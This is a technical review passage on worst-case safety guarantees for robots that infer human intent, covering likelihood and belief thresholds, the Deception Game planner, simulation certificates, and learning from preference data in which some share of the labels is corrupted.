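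Later planners of this kind still use a commitment time but no longer base it on the worst case. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) leaves a full theoretical analysis of when to commit outside its scope and uses an estimate that takes less computation. For each intent, the planner forecasts its own belief, assuming the person acts perfectly rationally and never changes plan, and finds when the entropy of that belief falls below a limit. The estimate is the latest of these times. In effect, the admissible set contains one action per intent. In the three-action example, this estimate gives two steps, whereas the set at δ = 0.2 gives 13 steps for goal A and no bound for goal B.

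Peters and colleagues tried several values for the entropy limit and kept the best-performing one, 0.25. With two intents, it corresponds to a belief of about 96% in one of them. In simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian and of highway overtaking, their planner failed in fewer than 1% of runs. A planner that did not account for future learning also failed in fewer than 1% of runs, but it was slower. Planners that relied on a single forecast failed significantly more often.

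One argument for the easily computed estimate is that the planner repeats it at every step, so the planned moment of commitment moves back if a pedestrian dithers. That works while the robot still has room to wait. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* gives each person a separate commitment time, because a nearby person usually reveals their intent before one further away. In 100 simulated crossings with two people, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Most failures occurred when the second person followed close behind the first or began to move late, which left the robot little time to react. In both studies the simulated people followed a plan for one of the listed intents, so neither shows how well the estimate works when someone is slow to reveal theirs.

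### How a person can delay recognition

The worst-case calculation also produces the behaviour that causes the delay. Bajcsy and colleagues applied it to a person crossing a living room towards one of two goals at 0.6 metres per second, with δ = 0.15. The path that misled the robot for longest was a zig-zag. Each step was at least 15% likely for somebody heading for the true goal, so every step was in the admissible set.

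*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, reports how long each path took to reveal the person's goal. For the first goal, the best path took 1.03 seconds and the zig-zag 5.13. For the second, the best path took 2.05 seconds and the zig-zag 3.08, but a helpful person could reveal the goal in 1.03 seconds by exaggerating their direction. These times are all multiples of about 1.03 seconds, so they probably stand for one, two, three and five observations. Someone stepping round toys on the floor might take much the same zig-zag path without meaning to deceive.

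The 2019 example of the pedestrian who either walks nearly straight or wanders at random shows why the bound is finite. A heading can take any value, so the model gives each one a probability density per radian. For the random walker, the density is 1 ÷ 2π, or about 0.16, in every direction. For the straight walker, it is 3.99 dead ahead and falls off quickly to either side. With δ = 0.3, every admitted heading has a density of at least 0.3 for the straight walker. Each admitted observation therefore multiplies the odds on straight walking by at least 0.3 ÷ 0.159, or about 1.88, so the belief in straight walking must rise.

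The learner starts at 10% and must reach 90%, so its odds must grow by a factor of 81. A learner that applies Bayes' rule once per observation needs at most seven observations, because each one multiplies the odds by at least 1.88, and 1.88 to the seventh power exceeds 81. Two are enough if the person walks straight ahead. The learner that Bansal and colleagues analysed updates its belief continuously, so they report times instead of counts, 3.2 seconds at best and 11.2 seconds at worst.

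The published value for the slowest admitted heading is 15 degrees. With the published standard deviation of 0.1 radians, however, the density drops to 0.3 at 13 degrees. At 15 degrees it would be 0.13, and a walker who kept to that heading would look more like a random walker with every step. The published angle is probably rounded, but only about a degree and a half separates a finite bound from no bound here.

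The same reasoning gives a quick test for any model. If δ is higher than every probability that a rival hypothesis gives to an action, then each admitted action is evidence for the true hypothesis, and a bound exists in any environment. A model can fail this test and still have a bound.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering δ in the walking example shows how sharply the bound can react. The table uses the learner that updates once per observation.

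| Threshold δ | Widest admitted heading | Share of a straight walker's headings left out | Worst-case observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13.0° | 2.3% | 7 |
| 0.20 | 14.0° | 1.4% | 20 |
| 0.17 | 14.4° | 1.2% | 67 |
| 0.16 | 14.5° | 1.1% | 830 |
| 0.15 | 14.7° | 1.0% | never guaranteed |

The set of people covered barely changes between the top row and the bottom, but the guarantee goes from a bound of seven observations to no bound. An engineer who picked 0.16 because it seemed cautious would conclude that the robot learns too slowly to be useful, while one who picked 0.3 would conclude that it learns at once. The bound disappears because one action gives almost no evidence for the truth, which is also why goal B lost its finite bound in the three-action example.

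According to Bansal and colleagues, the predicted region depends little on the starting belief when the threshold is low, and becomes overly optimistic when the threshold is too high. Their analyses and those of Bajcsy and colleagues use thresholds of 0.3, 0.27 and 0.15, and the thesis uses 0.02 for prediction. None of these values comes from measurements of how often people do unlikely things.

The thresholds are hard to compare because their meaning depends on how finely the analyst divides up the actions. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1 ÷ n, so a threshold of up to 1 ÷ n always leaves at least one action in the set. A threshold of 0.27 therefore always leaves an action when there are three steering rates, where the limit is one third, but it might exclude every action when there are 36 headings, where the limit is 0.028. A threshold on a probability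 density also depends on the units, so the 0.3 per radian in the walking example is about 0.005 per degree.

When there are few actions, a threshold that is too low also causes problems. At δ = 0.27, all three steering rates pass wherever the intent model gives each a probability of at least 0.27, as it does when their probabilities are nearly equal. The threshold removes no actions there, so the driver can stall the learner as freely as with no threshold. A bound is then possible only if the driver cannot stay in those places.

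One alternative is to fix the share of behaviour the set covers. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* describes a robot that takes the person's best action towards the goal and admits the range of actions around it that contains 95% of the probability. Such a set is never empty and doesn't depend on units. For the straight walker, the set extends to 11.2 degrees and gives a bound of four observations.

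But in the three-action example, 95% of the behaviour of people with goal A includes action b, so the guarantee disappears. The robot in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) also widens the range of possible actions when the person's movements stop fitting its model. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) likewise restricts a driver's possible actions according to how well the driver has followed the model. On recorded traffic, its safety monitor was less conservative than traditional methods.

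Conformal prediction can also set δ from data. It scores how badly a model fits each recorded case, then picks the cut-off that a chosen share of the cases stay within. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains that a new case falls inside the resulting set with the chosen probability if it comes from the same source as the recorded ones, but that the set need not be close to the full set of possible outcomes. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) applies the method to physical systems and gives each recorded trajectory a single score, so one cut-off covers all the time steps together and the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of steps.

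An engineer could apply the same recipe to people by scoring each recorded walk by its least likely step, given where the person turned out to be going, and setting δ so that 95% of walks score at least δ. This would give the threshold a meaning, but it might also show that no useful threshold exists. People who follow the model for goal A exactly avoid b for 13 steps only 25% of the time, so a threshold that covers 95% of them over 13 steps has to admit b, and then there is no bound.

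### Likely steps and unlikely sequences

The threshold checks each action separately. At δ = 0.2, it admits m for a person with goal A, who takes that action with probability 0.3. It therefore also admits 13 m's in a row, which such a person would produce only about once in six million times (probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁷). The guarantee is 13 steps long because it covers this sequence.

Any particular sequence of 13 actions is rare, and even 13 a's in a row have a probability of only 0.13%. It is fairer to compare how many people the learner has still not identified after a given number of steps. If people with goal A follow the model exactly, the learner reaches 90% belief in A within six steps for 92% of them, and within eight steps for 95%. By this measure, the threshold set looks bad because it gives a longer time and also leaves out the people who take b.

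However, the figures for six and eight steps depend on the model's frequencies. If a real person with goal A takes m nine times in ten and a otherwise, the learner identifies that goal within eight steps only 57% of the time, but the 13-step guarantee still holds. Bansal and colleagues say they treat all sufficiently likely actions alike so that the result does not rely on exact probabilities, which a designer can easily get wrong.

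Their test with a person who walks between the two goals on the robot's list shows the advantage. In the thesis version of the example, the first goal starts 45 degrees to one side, and the model's headings have a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the second goal is at the same angle on the other side, a step straight ahead is quite likely, with a density of 0.31 under either goal. That is slightly higher than the density of a step aimed directly at one goal, averaged over the two goals. Over many steps, however, random deviations should cancel out under the model, leaving the person well to one side, which is why the standard Bayesian predictor led to a collision.

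The belief-based set includes every step that is likely enough, so it also includes walking straight through the middle, even at a threshold of 0.2. A wheeled robot using this set changed course early and passed the person safely. When the same robot avoided everywhere the person could reach, it had to leave the test area.

Bajcsy tested the belief-based set more widely in simulation with δ = 0.02. In runs where the person headed for a listed goal with varying amounts of randomness, the predicted region took up about 45% of the space the person could reach, roughly twice as much as the standard predictor's. Further runs used seven goals missing from the list and seven obstacles unknown to the robot. The standard predictor became less accurate as the person's path departed further from the model. The belief-based set stayed more accurate, though not always right.

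### An intent missing from the list

These successes are all in prediction. The time to learn is the time until the learner believes the true hypothesis, so no such time exists if the person's real goal is not on the list. If the person walks midway between two goals, for example, the belief in each is still 50% at the guaranteed worst-case time. If that time passes and no hypothesis has reached 90%, the person has taken an excluded action or has an intent that is not on the list. A planner that checks the belief before it commits can keep guarding against both possibilities.

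A learner that becomes confident of the wrong thing is more dangerous. In one of the thesis simulations, a person heading for the second goal had to walk round an obstacle the robot did not know about, and the robot's belief in the first goal rose sharply as they did so. A check on the belief would not have caught the error, because the belief looked the same as it would for a person who wanted the first goal.

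Bajcsy and colleagues respond by adding a hypothesis that the model does not explain the person. They represent it with a rationality parameter of zero, which makes every action equally likely. The learner can come to assign this hypothesis a high probability when the person behaves strangely, and the robot can then keep its distance.

However, the threshold cannot give a worst-case time for that hypothesis. If each of n actions has probability 1 ÷ n, a threshold at or below 1 ÷ n admits all of them and a higher one admits none. If all are admitted, a person with no interest in the door may happen to walk straight towards it, and the learner will keep inferring that the door is the goal. For the bookshop, Bajcsy and colleagues computed only the shortest time, and warn that a robot that replans more slowly than this cannot react in time. Peters and colleagues, whose planner also starts from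 a fixed list of intents, leave discovering new intents automatically to future work.

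## Letting the admitted actions depend on what the learner believes

A car that has watched someone stroll beside the road for several seconds has some reason to stop preparing for that person to run into its path at 8 metres per second. A robot that guards against every possible action ignores this evidence. Other robots use what they have observed so far but don't account for what they will observe next. Tian and colleagues, for example, recompute a driver's possible actions after each observation, but each safety calculation keeps the new set fixed for the next two seconds, as if the car would learn nothing in that time.

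*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the set of admitted human actions change inside the calculation. The robot plans around what it will have learned by the time it has to act, and allows for a person who tries to mislead it.

### A set of actions for each type of person

Hu and colleagues assume that each person has a hidden type, such as a destination or way of travelling. The designers list the types in advance and give each one its own set of possible actions. In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road either on foot or on a Segway (a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up). The road runs from left to right in the overhead diagrams, so the person crosses by moving up or down.

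| Type | Speed along the road | Speed across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | up to 0.75 m/s either way | up to 2 m/s, up or down |
| Segway rider | up to 0.75 m/s either way | up to 8 m/s, down only |

The robot keeps a belief over the types, and the designers choose a belief threshold ε. The actions of a type count as possible only while the robot gives that type a probability of at least ε:

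admitted actions = the union of U_θ(x) over every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

Here U_θ(x) is the set of actions open to type θ in situation x, and b(θ) is the current belief in that type. The likelihood threshold δ removed individual actions that a person with a given goal would rarely take. The belief threshold instead removes all of a type's actions at once, and it treats actions within a type alike, however rare they are.

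With ε = 0.2 and an even belief, the car has to prepare for the person moving at any velocity from 8 m/s down to 2 m/s up, which covers a stretch of 10 metres after one second. If the belief in the Segway falls below 0.2, the stretch shrinks to 4 metres. If the belief in the pedestrian falls below 0.2, the car no longer has to prepare for upward movement, and the stretch shrinks to 8 metres.

At ε = 0, every type stays in the set whatever the robot believes, so the planner is fully robust. A threshold above 1/n, where n is the number of types, can exclude every type.

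In *Deception Game*, the actions of a type that has been dropped are admitted again as soon as the type's probability rises back to ε, and the safety calculation accounts for this in advance. Contingency planners, as Hu and colleagues describe them, instead discard an unlikely type permanently.

### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee assumes what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. At every moment, the person's next action must belong to the action set of at least one type to which the robot currently gives a probability of at least ε.

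This is an unusual assumption to make about a person, who cannot see the robot's belief. Hu and colleagues call the restriction inferential, as opposed to causal. A robot that starts out nearly certain that people do not cross highways does not thereby stop anyone from crossing. The assumption is that by the time somebody does cross, the robot will have seen enough to suspect it. It is therefore as much an assumption about the learner as about the person. For example, a burst of speed is admissible only if the robot suspects that the person is on a Segway.

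This approach can fail when a rider is slow. In the smaller version of the example, the learner scores each speed with a bell curve centred on the middle of a type's range, which is 0 for pedestrians and 4 m/s down for riders. Both curves have the same spread, so a speed of 2 m/s down favours neither type, and anything slower favours the pedestrian.

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 m/s (chosen for easy arithmetic) and the belief starts out even. A rider rolling down at 1 m/s adds 0.25 to the log-odds of "pedestrian" with each observation. After six observations the belief in the Segway is 18%, and the car stops preparing for anything faster than 2 m/s. If the rider now speeds up to 8 m/s, the inference hypothesis is false. One observation at the new speed brings the belief back to 50% and restores the wide set, but the car had already chosen its last action under a guarantee that did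 not cover the speed-up.

The same arithmetic limits how a type that has been ruled out can be reconsidered. Once the car has ruled out the Segway, every speed that remains admissible is either neutral or evidence for the pedestrian. Leaving measurement noise aside, the car can then reconsider the Segway only if the person violates the hypothesis. It can reconsider the pedestrian without a violation, because someone the car takes for a rider may slow down.

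The belief threshold is easier to interpret than the likelihood threshold. If people of the true type really do follow the learner's model, and the belief in that type starts at b, the chance that it ever falls below ε is at most

(1 − b) ÷ b × ε ÷ (1 − ε)

This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result about likelihood ratios. If the learner starts out considering the types equally likely, the limit is 25% for ε = 0.2 and about 5% for ε = 0.05. The hypothesis fails less often than this, since a person whose type has dropped out may still act in ways that another type allows. The limit does not cover the slow rider, who does not behave like the learner's typical rider at all. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the learner on a large dataset, and they list the need to choose it carefully as a limitation of the method.

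### Planning with the belief as part of the state

The safety calculation is again a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent. The state z now holds the belief as well as everyone's position, and the opponent may use only the actions admitted at z:

V(z) = the smaller of g(z) and [the larger of ℓ(z) and W(z)]

W(z) = the maximum, over the robot's actions, of [the minimum, over the person's actions admitted at z, of V at the next z]

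The margin g(z) turns negative when the robot fails by hitting the person or leaving the road. The margin ℓ(z) is zero or more once the robot has reached its destination. Each pair of actions moves the robot and the person and changes the belief, so the next z may have a different set of admitted actions. The full equation also takes the worst case over small disturbances and measurement errors. If V(z) is zero or more and the inference hypothesis holds from then on, the robot has a strategy that reaches the destination without failing.

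Both players can now gain by influencing the robot's belief. The person may behave ambiguously to keep a dangerous option open, and the robot may force the person to reveal their type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway speeds for 4.4 seconds, so the car could not tell which they were. The car then steered left. To stay in its way, the person had to move up, which a Segway rider in this model cannot do. This identified the person as a pedestrian, who could move back down at no more than 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed in front.

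The guarantee does not require the robot ever to learn the person's type. A person whose actions are unrestricted can keep the robot uncertain forever, but then both types stay above the threshold, so the admitted set stays wide and the robot stays as careful as the fully robust planner. It takes longer but stays safe. The danger is that the robot becomes confident in the wrong type.

### Trials that respect the assumption and trials that break it

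Hu and colleagues first tested a five-dimensional version, with the person confined to a line, that was small enough to solve almost exactly on a grid. They compared their planner with three others. The optimistic planner prepares only for the type with the highest current probability in its belief. The contingency planner guards against every type except those below the threshold, and the fully robust planner guards against both types throughout. Each planner faced the same 1,000 random scenarios, which differed in starting positions, initial belief and hidden type.

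In the first set of trials, the person followed the inference hypothesis with ε = 0.2. In the second, the person could also use the actions of types with a probability as low as 5%, while the Deception Game planner still assumed a 20% minimum.

| Planner | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
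| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Fully robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the assumption held, the Deception Game planner was as safe as the fully robust planner and about a quarter faster. It took only 0.24 seconds longer than the optimistic planner, which failed in one trial out of nine. When the person broke the assumption, the Deception Game planner's failure rate rose from zero to 3.3%. It was still faster than the contingency planner, which failed in 3.7% of trials, but with 1,000 trials that difference in failure rates is too small to show that it was safer.

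The full example has 18 dimensions: five for the car, two for the person, two for the belief over types and nine for the belief over possible destinations. A grid with 20 points in each dimension would need more than 10²³ cells. Hu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which neural networks for the robot and the opponent improve by playing against each other in simulation. The four planners again faced 1,000 scenarios each, against four kinds of simulated person. The table gives the share of trials that ended in failure and, in brackets, the share that ended in failure or without an arrival within 10 seconds.

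| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Fully robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who keeps to the hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| The same adversary, free to break it | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary trained without the belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
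| Walker heading for a destination, with some noise | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The Deception Game planner did best when the hypothesis restricted the adversary or the person was not exploiting the belief. Against the adversary who could break the hypothesis, its failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. The fully robust planner failed in only 8.1% of those trials, but it got across in time without failure in just 15.6%, compared with 63.6% for the Deception Game planner.

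An exact solution for the robust planner would keep the car safe from any starting point that it rated safe, as it did in five dimensions. In the large system the robust planner can fail because it is also a neural network, and its estimates of which situations are safe contain errors. The simulated adversaries are imperfect too. An ideal adversary could never do worse with more actions to choose from, but the robust planner failed less often against the adversary with more freedom (8.1%) than against the restricted one (22.3%). A more skilful adversary might therefore have produced higher failure rates throughout the table. Hu and colleagues say that they can offer no theoretical guarantee once reinforcement learning approximates the solution, even where the hypothesis holds.

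The robot can stay safe even when the hypothesis is violated. In another run, it began with a 92% belief that the person would not cross and 1% on each of the eight other destinations, with ε = 0.05. The person crossed anyway, then abruptly turned back towards a destination that the robot had set aside. The robot updated its belief in time, and the car passed safely. In the same situation, the optimistic and contingency planners hit the person, and the robust planner stopped and never got through. This is a single scenario, and the 36.4% is a better guide to what a determined adversary can do.

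The belief threshold also doesn't help with a person who fits none of the types. In the road example, a runner crossing upwards at 3 m/s is outside both sets even at ε = 0. Tian and colleagues guard against this by estimating how well a driver fits their model and widening the set when the fit is poor. When they removed that estimate, the robot collided with a distracted driver in 25% of simulated roundabout merges. With the estimate in place, the robot never hit the driver, but it intervened almost as often as a monitor that guarded against everything.

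### The same assumption at a shared table

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, used the inference hypothesis for a robot arm and a person reaching for objects on the same table. A learned model predicts several ways the person might move. The belief threshold drops the improbable ones, and a likelihood threshold then trims what is left. The predictions also depend on the robot's own plan, because a person may switch to another object when the robot reaches for theirs.

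In 1,000 simulated trials the arm collided with the modelled person in 1.9% of cases and took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object. A fully robust arm collided in 1.4% and took 2.6 seconds. Pandya and colleagues then changed how the person behaved without retraining the robot. The collision rate was 1.8% with a person who never switched objects and 3.8% with one who always went for the object that seemed to be the robot's goal.

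That is a much smaller rise than in the road example, probably because the person only chose awkward objects, whereas the adversary in the road example had learned how to cause failures. Pandya and colleagues also suggest that the thresholds make the set large enough to cover people who differ somewhat from the model.

### Replacing the hypothesis with a failure rate

Because the hypothesis can fail and the neural network has errors, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (June 2026) tests safety in simulation instead of proving it for every admitted action. Hu runs the finished system many times, counts the unsafe runs and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

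The calculation comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, who devised it for systems without a second agent. Draw N starting points at random from those the system rates safe, simulate each one and let k be the number of unsafe runs. Then find the smallest failure rate r for which

the sum, from i = 0 to k, of C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001

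C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer unsafe runs if the true failure rate were r. The true failure rate is then at most r, unless the sample was so lucky that it would occur less than once in 100,000 attempts. Even with no failures in 20,000 runs, r would be about 0.06%.

Hu applied this to the 18-dimensional road example, using 10-second runs against an opponent that had learned to cause failures. Of 20,000 runs, 438 (2.19%) were unsafe. The certified safety level is 97.34%.

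Hu also counted the runs in which the person acted outside the admitted set, violating the inference hypothesis. This happened in 475 runs, of which 338 (71%) were unsafe. The hypothesis held throughout the other 19,525 runs, of which only 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe. Most of the unsafe runs therefore involved a failure of the learner's hypothesis, which suggested a way to avoid them.

Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting points to predict from the starting situation whether the learner would go wrong later in the run. The robot uses the planner only if the classifier expects the learner to be reliable. Hu then drew 20,000 new starting points from the smaller region that the classifier accepts and repeated the test.

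| | All starts rated safe | Only starts where the classifier trusts the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unsafe runs | 438 | 107 |
| Unsafe runs in which the learner had failed | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The drawback is that the system rejects some cases. On a separate test set of 200,000 starting points, the classifier rejected 4.67% and misjudged 0.92%. After a rejection, a car with driver assistance could hand control back to the driver, and a robot with a more cautious backup planner could switch to it.

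The 99.21% doesn't apply to rejected cases, so the overall benefit depends on what happens to them. If 4.67% of real starts were rejected, the fallback would have to keep about 59% of them safe for the overall safety rate to match the 97.34% certified without the classifier. That is easy for a cautious planner, but perhaps not for a driver who has to take over without warning.

Hu also tried raising the certified level without a classifier, by requiring a larger safety margin at the start. Raising the required value of V from 0.1 to 0.7 lifted the certificate from 97.34% to 98.7%, still below what the classifier achieved. It also ruled out starting points everywhere, including many where the learner would have worked well.

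### A certificate for one simulated opponent

The 2023 guarantee covers every person who follows the inference hypothesis, provided the solution is exact. The 2026 certificate needs neither condition, but all 20,000 runs used the same opponent, a fixed neural network. It bounds how often the car fails against that opponent over 10 seconds, from starting points drawn in the same way. It gives no bound for any other opponent, including people who follow the hypothesis. Hu describes this guarantee as distributional, not a worst case over all admissible opponents.

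Hu argues that the test is still useful because the opponent is good at exploiting the robot, and less aggressive people should usually cause no more failures. The 2023 results partly support this, since the Deception Game planner failed less often against gentler people. But the optimistic and contingency planners both failed more often against the ordinary walker than against the adversary trained without the belief, so gentler people do not always cause fewer failures. The argument also does not cover an adversary more dangerous than the one in the test.

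In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) asked whether it was enough for an autonomous vehicle to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and argued that statistical methods also need robust assurances under a vetted set of operating conditions. The 2026 certificate falls short of that standard, so it should be used with a worst-case fallback, which Hu also recommends when the learner is unreliable.

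The certificate also assumes that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of interactions. The simulated runs already include this opponent's reactions to this planner, so the assumption would become a problem when engineers update the planner or real people react differently from the opponent. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call a change caused by the robot's own behavior an endogenous distribution shift. For example, when a robot starts to keep a greater distance, people move differently around it, and data from before the change no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit collect new data after each change and recalibrate until the robot's margins settle.

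To measure how badly an old calibration can fail, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a nearby car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. They drew a region around the predicted path that should have contained the pedestrian in 90% of runs. When the region was calibrated only once, it contained the pedestrian in almost none of them.

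The remedy is to recalibrate after every change of plan, then widen the region before the next one. The extra width is the size of the change multiplied by a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. This kept the region at its 90% target. Its radius was about 0.78 metres, compared with about 0.54 for the calibration that failed. In a second simulation, with drones that had all learned to avoid one another, even the old calibration led to no collisions, because the other drones' behaviour barely changed.

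The method works only if the designers know or can estimate the limit on the pedestrian's reaction. It therefore still depends on an assumption about the person. That assumption excludes someone who leaps backwards when the car swerves slightly, though it no longer specifies which actions people may take.

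## Admitting arbitrary answers, but only a limited share of them

When a developer trains a language model on human choices between pairs of answers, some annotators will misread a question, click at random or answer out of spite, and the developer doesn't know which ones. If the analysis allows both choices at every comparison, no number of comparisons guarantees learning. Excluding choices below a likelihood threshold doesn't help much either. Where people prefer the better answer 60% of the time, a threshold can restore the guarantee only by excluding the choice they make the other 40% of the time.

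Theorists of learning from comparisons therefore usually let a person give either answer to any question, but assume that at most a share α of all the answers depart from the intent model.

### The comparison model and the corrupted share

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from a set of paired trajectories. A trajectory is a record of what a system did, such as a robot's motion or a language model's answer. If the two have rewards r₀ and r₁, the person prefers the second with probability

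P(second preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₀), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. With a reward gap of 0.41, people prefer the better trajectory 60% of the time, and with a gap of 2.20, they prefer it 90% of the time.

An attacker inspects the whole dataset and replaces up to a share α of its items with anything. The learner knows α but not which items changed. The assumption covers carelessness as well as malice, because an attacker could produce any answer a careless person gives.

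Statisticians also use weaker versions. In Huber contamination, each answer comes from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the intent model and Q can be any distribution, so which answers are arbitrary is random. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also describes an "oblivious" adversary, who must choose the changes before seeing the data. Mandal and colleagues call their own assumption Huber contamination, but their attacker sees everything first, so theirs is the strongest of these versions.

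### What wrong answers do to one comparison

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and those who follow the model prefer the better one with probability p. Under Huber contamination, the share of votes for the better answer ends up between (1 − α)p and (1 − α)p + α, depending on what the arbitrary voters do. With enough votes, the majority is certain to favour the better answer only if (1 − α)p exceeds one half. This means α must be below about 0.44 when p is 0.9, and below about 0.17 when p is 0.6.

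Below that limit the learner still doesn't find out how much better the answer is. With p = 0.6, α = 0.1 and 10,000 votes, about 9,000 voters follow the model, and about 5,400 of them choose the better answer. The other 1,000 can vote either way, so the better answer gets between 54% and 64% of the votes. A learner that treats this share as p infers a reward gap anywhere from 0.16 to 0.58, when the true gap is 0.41. Collecting ten million votes would not narrow this range.

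The majority can also be right without the learner being able to tell. A 54% share could come from an answer that people really prefer 60% of the time, with every arbitrary vote against it, or from one that they prefer 49% of the time, with every arbitrary vote for it. To rule out the second explanation, the learner has to see a share above (1 + α) ÷ 2, the most a worse answer could get. A learner that knows beforehand that no preference is closer than 60 to 40 doesn't need this extra margin.

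An attacker who chooses which votes to change can do more damage than random changes would. If 6,000 of the same 10,000 votes honestly favour the better answer, switching 1,000 of them produces a tie. The table gives the largest tolerable α for each situation.

| Arbitrary votes | What the learner needs | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall at random | Majority favours the better answer | 0.44 | 0.17 |
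| Fall at random | Proof that the majority is right | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Chosen by an attacker | Majority favours the better answer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chosen by an attacker | Proof that the majority is right | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Wrong answers also slow learning. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that people prefer the first answer 60 to 40 or that they prefer the second by the same margin. Each vote then moves the log-odds by 0.405 toward the hypothesis it favors, and belief in the true hypothesis reaches 90% once the answer people prefer leads by six votes. With honest voters this takes 30 votes on average. If each vote has a one in ten chance of being arbitrary, and all the arbitrary votes go against the truth, it takes 75. When the share of arbitrary votes, α, reaches 1/6, the lead no longer grows on average. The actual number of votes needed varies because even honest votes can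 favor the wrong answer by chance, so the guarantees in this field hold with high probability and not for every sequence of answers.

All this assumes that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the questions, but the contamination model doesn't require that. If 1,000 questions get ten answers each and a tenth of all answers can be wrong, then every answer to 100 of the questions can be wrong. The learner can then correct those 100 only by using what it has learned from the other 900. The theorems therefore assume that the questions have something in common, typically that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

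### Guarantees for a whole dataset

Mandal and colleagues find the feature weights that best explain the best-fitting fraction 1 − α of the data and ignore the rest. If the data vary enough along every combination of features that their measure of coverage is at least 5α, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to α. With less complete coverage, the shortfall grows with the square root of α or, for one of their algorithms, with the fourth root of α. At α = 0.01, these three rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that can be large.

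In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) reach the same near-proportional and square-root rates for systems of several agents that each have their own preferences. The proportional rate is the best possible with full coverage. It is still unknown whether the square-root rate, which applies with less coverage, can be improved.

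Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, took a different route. They add a separate shift to the reward gap in each comparison, so a large shift can turn a strong preference around, and assume that most shifts are zero. Their learner estimates the rewards and the shifts together and pays a penalty for every shift it uses. If s of the n answers have a shift, the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times

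4s ÷ n + C × (number of situation-action pairs) ÷ n

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, as it would with clean answers. The first term vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. If a fixed share α of the answers is wrong, then s = αn, and the first term stays at 4α however large n gets.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the share of wrong labels in real preference data does not shrink as more data come in. They prove that a learner can recover the direction of people's preferences (the relative weights of the features) even when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. But the proof requires other strong assumptions: every wrong label is the exact reverse of an honest one, the learner starts from an estimate that points roughly the right way, and the reward gaps keep growing with the dataset, so that people become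 nearly unanimous on most comparisons.

A learner needs something like the last condition to identify which labels are wrong. Suppose it already knows the true rewards and has to judge whether one label was reversed. If there is a 50% chance of reversal, the learner will be wrong with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the probability that the original label favoured the better answer. For a 60 to 40 preference, that is 40%. Luo and colleagues' theorem requires odds of more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of the better answer on every comparison before the learner can be confident of finding every reversed label among 20,000.

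### A bound that grows in step with the errors

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a system that goes on collecting feedback while it learns. In each of K rounds the system produces one trajectory with its current policy and another with a fixed reference policy, and M sources (annotators or automated judges) each say which they prefer. An ideal judge would prefer the new trajectory with some probability p*, given by the comparison model. Source m prefers it with probability pₘ. The assumption about people is that, for every source,

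the sum over all K rounds of |pₘ − p*| ≤ ω

and that this holds whatever comparisons the system generates. A source that answers arbitrarily in a share α of the rounds uses up at most αK of this budget. The budget can also cover a source that is slightly off in every round.

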